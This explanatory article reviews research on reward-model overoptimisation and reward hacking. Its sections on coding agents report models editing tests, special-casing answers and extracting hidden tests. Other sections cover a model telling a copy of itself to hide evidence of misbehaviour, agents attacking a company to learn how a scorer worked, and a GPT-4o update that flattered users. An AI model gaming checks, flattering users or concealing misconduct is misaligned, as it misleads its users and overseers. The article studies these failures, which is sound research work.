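Gold reward is measured from the starting model's average, in standard deviations. The constant α describes how fast it rises at first under best-of-n sampling, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the first formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
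|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2 and falls to zero at twice that distance. Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, so a developer who stops too early or goes somewhat too far loses little here.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small changes, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. The formula puts the peak gain at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

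Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence from the starting model at its peak than the other method did. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. A model that switched from British to American spelling, for example, would have a higher KL divergence even if neither score changed. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimisation within one method but a poor way to compare methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

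Larger reward models reduced overoptimisation, but the size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started with better answers.

### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

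Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped. Using four times as many comparisons improved the models, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for how far a developer should let a model diverge from its starting point during optimisation. The theory assumes that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution, and that the developer has *M* comparisons and allows a KL divergence from the starting model of at most *K*. The achievable gain is then roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. If *K* is smaller, the developer could safely optimise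 further. If log *M* is smaller, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers, and further divergence only adds risk. The allowed divergence should therefore grow in proportion to log *M*.

More comparisons therefore bring severely diminishing returns. Increasing their number from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which roughly doubles the KL divergence the data can support but raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

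Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. But log *M* without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to tell the two apart, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than for the exact formula. They leave tests with human preferences, and with reinforcement learning that changes the language model, for future work.

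### What the gold model leaves untested

The gold model's scores define what counts as good in these experiments, so the experiments leave out any gap between what raters prefer and which answers are better. If raters reward flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too, and its scores will keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

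The gold model may also be too similar to the models trained on its labels. All the reward models in the 2022 experiment had the same basic design, and Gao and colleagues warned that the models' errors may be correlated. If so, the scores of a reward model trained on human judgements could diverge from those judgements sooner than the smaller models' scores diverged from the gold model's. The researchers also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution about extrapolating the curves to models that could.

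Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a large reward model in place of people as the "true" reward for a language model, as Gao and colleagues had. They had planned to train directly on the true reward for each task to show the best achievable result. They left this out for the language model because, with enough optimisation, its true reward could be hacked too.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues extended this work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) to methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates too, with half the typical error of a simple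 quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove it, so length was not the only cause. But GPT-4 is also a proxy for human judgement, and it may share some of people's weaknesses as a judge.

### Why the true reward turns down

In the driving test, stricter selection always raised the winners' average skill, but by less than it raised their average score. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds for a reward model if quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Such errors can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. Errors with heavier tails could make it fall, but Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads to unusual answers, which the reward model had little training in scoring.

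Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on a learned reward model. They describe a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of it by moving further in that direction.

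A hiker on a fenced plain can illustrate the argument. She wants to go as far north as possible, but her compass points north-east. At first, following it takes her north as well as east. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of due east. Each kilometre she walks along the fence takes her 0.42 kilometres further north-east, but also 0.34 kilometres south. The compass was off by 45 degrees from the start, but the error did no harm until the fence stopped her from walking straight north-east.

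This tends to get worse as optimisation continues. Each time the path meets another side of the shape, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so each step gains less proxy reward and is more likely to reduce the true reward.

The hiker can use the same geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose she knows only that her compass is wrong by at most 45 degrees in either direction. Any path that turns more than 45 degrees from the compass direction might lead away from her goal. Each kilometre on such a path takes her less than sin 45°, or 0.71 kilometres, towards the north-east. Each kilometre along the fence takes her only 0.42 kilometres in that direction, so she should stop when she reaches it. Karwowski and colleagues' rule likewise stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum, where θ is the largest possible angle between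 the proxy and true rewards.

They tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program looks for a goal while avoiding a cliff. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell. The pairs of true and proxy rewards were partly random, so that figure doesn't indicate how often developers' proxies will fail. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

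The rule also requires a reliable upper limit, θ, on the proxy's error. If the developer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge the true reward directly, which is expensive, but the experts need to judge only a sample.

### When does overoptimisation become reward hacking?

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, in order to exclude two kinds of case. In the first, a developer optimises a reward that never had anything to do with the goal, so the bad result is no surprise. In the second, optimisation produces mediocre results that are still better than before, so calling it hacking seems too strong.

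A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When a program optimised average speed, its cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The correlation under ordinary driving did not reveal this problem because human drivers hardly ever block a slip road that way.

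Under this definition, reward hacking requires more than overoptimisation. In the best-of-n example, gold reward starts to fall at *d* = 2, but reward hacking begins only after *d* = 4, when the answers become worse than those of the starting model. At *d* = 3, a quarter of the possible gain in gold reward has been lost, but this does not yet count as reward hacking.

### Penalties for distance

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to work out how far it is safe to move. They measure distance with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average, so χ² penalises rare behaviour much more heavily.

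If *r* is the correlation under the reference policy, and gains are in standard deviations, they prove that:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) ÷ *r*

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.41. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 5, the lower bound would be −0.43, so the true reward might have fallen. This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty based on χ².

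They compared penalties in five tasks. The table shows the true reward in two of them, with higher figures being better:

| Training | Language model | Insulin control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy only, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | Same as for actions | −47.6 |

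Training without a penalty produced reward hacking in both tasks. For the language model, either penalty prevented it and gave a modest improvement. χ² outperformed KL by 0.13, but results under the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs, so the evidence that χ² works better for language models is weak.

The insulin task shows a larger difference. The proxy rewarded low spending on insulin, while the true reward was the patient's health. A program that gives slightly too little insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the resulting situations, not just in the actions, prevented this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chatbot reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train models over long conversations or on tasks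 that use tools.

These results are probably better than a developer would achieve in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights and reported results for the one with the best true reward, which a developer couldn't observe. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

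### Ensembles and the worst possible reward

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest. An answer that exploits one model's error will then get a low score unless the others make the same error. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may share many errors, and combining their scores doesn't correct these.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested an ensemble method and found only a limited improvement in true reward over the reference policy. The method's inventors had already concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

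Their own method considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy, it finds the reward that would make that policy look worst, and it trains the language model to do as well as possible on that one. The worst case turns out to have a formula:

worst-case gain = *r* × gain in proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.25, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.50, compared with 0.41 under Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. Its guarantee is stronger because it gives the exact worst case rather than a lower bound on it.

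Across the experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and, for the language model, than the ensemble. This is expected, because the new method optimises worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues describe its performance on the true reward only as competitive. Part of the older method's weakness was practical. It relies on a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and training that network for longer improved the method's worst-case results.

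Both methods need a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language model. The language-model task again used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training and update the reward model, so that it learns about the unusual answers that optimisation produces. Updating it in *k* equal stages would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward if Gao and colleagues' formula held for each stage. They derived this result from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Wang and colleagues, however, argue that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots. New comparisons from the same kind of rater would not close the preference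 gap either.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's main account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

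This was mostly a preference gap, because a reward model that perfectly predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still have favoured agreement. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, but these measures captured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so they could not be used to check it. Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery.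 The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

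OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the metrics looked good. Testers' impressions are hard to quantify, but they were a useful check because nobody had trained the model to produce favourable ones. A test for flattery will likewise be useful as long as developers don't train the model to score well on it.

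## Automated tests as rewards and scores for AI agents

A computer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly by running it and comparing the result with the right answer, so no human rater is needed. For tasks like this, AI companies now often train language models with automated checks instead of reward models, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Flattery and a confident tone don't help a program pass these checks. But the checks are still a proxy because they cover only part of what the user wanted, and models have passed them in many ways without doing the task.

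### Passing without solving

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It takes very little computation and usually gives the same result every time, so a developer can score millions of attempts. A test also applies the same rule to every program, whereas a reward model can mistakenly give an unusual answer a high score.

Developers also use such tests to compare finished models. They mostly test agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files over many steps. In the benchmark SWE-bench, an agent receives a description of a real fault in open-source software and has to fix it by changing the code. Some tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

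The target is software that does what the user asked. Suppose the test for a sorting program uses three lists. A program could store the three sorted lists and return them, but it would fail on any other list. This is special-casing, and it resembles Volkswagen's test-recognition software. If the test only checks that the output is in order, a program could exploit the omission by always returning an empty list. Finally, an agent could interfere with the scorer by changing the test or the recorded result, so that any sorting program would pass.

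### Qualities that no test covers

Code can pass its tests and still be unusable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this problem in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four software maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems without knowing whether a person or a program had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for faults.

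The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the original human fixes, which the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted all the results for this strictness. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The tests left out much of what the maintainers wanted, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted doesn't show that the agents gamed anything.

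Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that optimising for the tests makes agents neglect whatever the tests leave out. They adapt the multitask model of a teacher's bonus. A piece of work has many qualities, and the evaluation checks only some of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort as if each quality were worth:

checked quality: λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true value

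unchecked quality: (1 − λ) × true value

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the checks rather than by the principal's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unchecked quality than the principal would want, and usually puts in less. They also prove that the agent always produces less total value than it could.

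Suppose correctness and readability are equally valuable, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The tests check only correctness, and the reward for correctness equals its true value. The principal would split 100 units of effort evenly. If λ is 0.5, the agent splits them 80 to 20 and loses 5 per cent of the value. If λ is 0.9, it splits them 99 to 1 and loses 23 per cent. The theorem guarantees some loss, but its size depends on λ and the rewards.

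Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every tool and every pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools, but 10 per cent with 100.

Lower coverage doesn't by itself increase the loss, though. With many equally valuable qualities and λ at 0.5, the loss is 5 per cent of the value when half of them are checked and 3.5 per cent when a tenth are, because a few checks divert little effort from the other qualities. The loss grows if the total reward stays the same but is spread over fewer checks. If that total always equals the combined value of all the qualities, the loss is 11 per cent when half are checked and 45 per cent when a tenth are. A single test of the final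 result might also cover many combinations of tools.

### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

A pass normally doesn't show whether an agent solved the task or gamed the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by using tests that no honest solution can pass. It used a language model to alter the tests in two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. One version changes a single expected answer, for example to 3 where the task implies 2. The other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass should therefore be the result of gaming.

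The researchers made 349 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, after removing any whose altered tests accepted either the original fix or unchanged code. They made another 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to 10 times.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. On tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Gaming was much rarer on the shorter problems. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of those with one altered answer. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing.

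Agents gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a complicated project, an agent has to understand a lot of code even to cheat. The percentages come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents may also have passed a few times without cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, agents almost never passed, and most of the exceptions seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected demands.

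In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Rewarding a model for gaming may also teach it other bad behaviour. Anthropic reported this effect, which it called emergent misalignment, in a 2025 study of its own production training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute reported some misalignment outside a company's production training too. They have published their models and data.

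### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Regulations, like tests, set measurable conditions and leave part of their purpose unstated. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, examined whether ordinary reward training would lead a model to find loopholes in regulations. They built 72 simulated settings. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed a known loophole, such as a way for companies to use bankruptcy law to shed liabilities. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

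The model reads the regulation and the rules for scoring outcomes, then writes a plan. A second language model turns the plan into actions, works out their consequences under fixed rules and gives the plan a score. The reward depends on how that score compares with other plans' scores, with a bonus for beating the best so far. Whenever a plan successfully exploits a loophole, the researchers' system adds a rule against it, and later plans that break the rule earn nothing. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but closing each one led it to find another.

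In the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. Of the strategies it found, 91 per cent matched one of those loopholes. The untrained model found 54 per cent of the loopholes when the researchers sampled the same number of plans from it, so training added only about seven percentage points. Some of the loopholes may also have been described in the model's pretraining data, because the researchers took the settings from news reports, forums and policy documents.

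The trained model can rely less on memory in the invented worlds, where about a third of its distinct strategies matched no planted loophole. Liu and colleagues count these as novel, but nobody tried them outside the simulation, where a court or an inspector might reject them. Human annotators checked a sample of the simulator's translations of plans into actions and accepted about 90 per cent. This supports the scoring but doesn't show whether the simulated consequences are realistic.

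### One model, three time horizons

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

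To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the success rates on shorter and longer tasks and finds where it crosses 50 per cent. In an invented example, an agent attempts 10 tasks that take people one hour, 10 that take four hours and 10 that take 16 hours. It honestly completes 9, 8 and 4 of them, and it cheats on three of the 16-hour tasks. The table shows how the treatment of those three runs changes the estimate, next to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

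| Cheating runs | Example: 16-hour successes | Example: horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 | 12 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 7 | 26 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 90 hours | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In the example, how three of the 30 runs are counted changes the horizon more than sevenfold. When they don't count as failures, the success rate is still above half on the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR has the same difficulty. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Leaving out the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why its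 interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but agents may not cheat at random. Changing how the same runs are counted cannot show how the model would have done without cheating.

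METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that fail correct work

Tests can also reject good programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function name that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description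 left out. For example, one problem's tests came from a change that had fixed three faults, but its description covered only one.

The engineers chose problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4 per cent is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

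GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the correct version of the software that had introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so they had seen this material in training. A badly written test can therefore favour a model that has memorised the original fix over one that works out a different but equally good fix.

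OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3 must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers considered this the most common flaw in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

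Flawed tests may do more harm when used to train agents than when used to rank them. If a test rejects all correct programs, only attempts that game it earn a reward.

### Hidden tests, review and penalties

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance. This worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't prevent special-casing. Agents can sometimes learn about hidden tests. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Hidden tests can also be incomplete. Agents don't see the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but METR's maintainers rejected half of the changes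 that passed them.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced gaming on short problems. GPT-5 gamed 92 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests under loose instructions, but only 1 per cent when told to stop if a test was wrong. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions only reduced the rate from 66 to 54 per cent. An explicit option to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised honest success from 80 to 83 per cent and gaming from 33 to 38 per cent.

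Reviewers can look for gaming in an agent's record of its work. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as reviewers, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger tasks. A reviewer missed one case in which the agent contradicted the task to pass the test and justified this as keeping the software compatible with older versions. Human maintainers notice problems that tests don't cover, but they are too slow to score every attempt in training, and they disagree with one another's decisions.

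Penalties have been less effective. In the simulated regulations, Liu and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed the discovery of loopholes but didn't stop it. Language models wrote new rules to close the loopholes, but these rules often blocked only the simplest versions.

A penalty also applies only to gaming that somebody detects, so it can teach a model to hide it. To reduce the pressure on its models to conceal their intentions, OpenAI doesn't train them to change their written reasoning. METR regards this as good practice. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by a model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to evade detection.

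## When optimising a proxy harms the target: formal results

In Andhra Pradesh, paying teachers for test scores raised learning. Training chatbots on a reward model improved their answers at first and then made them worse. Mathematical models help to explain when each result occurs, but "harm" has two meanings in this work. Further optimisation may lower the target from a level it had already reached, or it may leave the target lower than it was before any optimisation. Many of the theorems establish only the first, milder kind of harm.

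### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the relation between a proxy and its target.

In the regressional mechanism, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, so the driving test's prizewinners were less skilful than their scores suggested even when nobody gamed the test.

In the extremal mechanism, optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. The relation may only have been an approximation, as when a straight line fits a gentle curve over a short range but misses it badly further out. Or the relation may change. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. This mechanism affects reward models when optimisation produces unusual answers that they had little training to score.

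The causal mechanism starts with an action by the principal. Someone who uses past wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The Bank of England's money equations failed in a similar way in the early 1970s, after the Bank's own reform changed how banks competed for deposits.

In the adversarial mechanism, someone whose aims differ from the principal's breaks the relation between proxy and target, as Volkswagen's engineers and Colombian officials did. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect if the principal's own reward gave that person the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

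An adversary must use one of the other mechanisms, so many cases involve two. Georgian families just above the benefit cut-off asked for a second interview, which gave them another chance of an error in their favour, so their case is both adversarial and regressional. Plug-in hybrids are both adversarial and causal, because a carmaker can lower the official emissions figure by fitting a larger battery, whether or not anybody charges it. A language model that exploits a reward model is an extremal case, and is also adversarial only if the model has aims of its own.

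### Why a high correlation guarantees little

Even the regressional mechanism can cause serious harm if a few errors are very large. Suppose the target is normally distributed across a million candidates, with a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score equals the target, except that a recording mistake adds 10 points to one score in a thousand, chosen at random. The correlation between score and target is 0.95, much higher than the driving test's 0.71.

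The table gives the average target of those chosen, next to the results for normally distributed errors:

| Share chosen by score | Rare large errors, correlation 0.95 | Normal errors, correlation 0.95 | Normal errors, correlation 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 2.43 | 2.54 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | About 0 | 3.21 | 2.38 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.75 | 3.77 | 2.80 |

The top 1 per cent contains 10,000 people, 1,000 of them because of mistaken scores. The other 9,000 have target values high enough to keep the group's average high. The top 0.1 per cent consists entirely of the 1,000 people with mistaken scores, whose average target value is no better than that of the whole population. With normal errors, tighter selection keeps raising the average target value, as it did in the driving test. A proxy with a correlation of 0.71 and normal errors is therefore much better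 for choosing the top thousand than one with a correlation of 0.95 and rare large errors.

The average recovers in the last row because all the errors are the same size. Among the 1,000 people with an extra 10 points, those with the highest scores also have the highest target values. The average does not recover in this way if errors vary in size with no upper limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general case. They model the score as the target plus an independent error, select the top fraction by score, and calculate how the correlation between score and target within that fraction changes as it shrinks. The result depends on the tails of the target and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each.

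With a normal target and normal errors, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly. In the simplest case, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed. Once the cut-off is above 1, raising it by a given amount removes the same proportion of candidates at every level of the target, so the mix of candidates stops changing. If the errors average 0.2, the average target value among selected candidates rises to 0.81 and stays there however strict the selection becomes.

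Power-law errors have much heavier tails. With the parameter that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call β set to 4, errors above 20 are one-eighth as common as errors above 10, and errors above 40 are one-eighth as common as those above 20. A candidate who needs a larger error to pass the cut-off also tends to pass it by more. If the cut-off is 11, candidates with a target of 1 need an error of at least 10, and those who get one have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. Candidates with a target of 0 need an error of at least 11, and those who get one have an average error and score of 16.5. Among candidates who pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of a lower target. As selection tightens, the average target among those who pass first rises, then falls sharply and approaches the average of the whole population.

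If the target also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the target or the error has the heavier tail. When the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among those chosen approaches 1, so a proxy with large errors can still be excellent at finding a few exceptional candidates. When the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually becomes negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest from these results that choosing a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation in the whole population, can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the choice only to about the top half, and choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is too cautious as a general rule. In the example with recording mistakes, the rule sets a limit of 32 per cent, but the average target keeps rising until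 the share chosen falls to about 0.9 per cent. In one of their own cases, where target and error both follow a power law, the reversal came only at about one candidate in four million, but the rule would have stopped selection at one in 256.

Independent errors also can't make selection worse than choosing at random. A candidate with a higher target value needs less luck to pass any given cut-off, so is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower value. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors depend on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can then be unlimited, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target. In their example, extreme errors are more common among candidates with very low target values, so the strictest selection picks the worst candidates.

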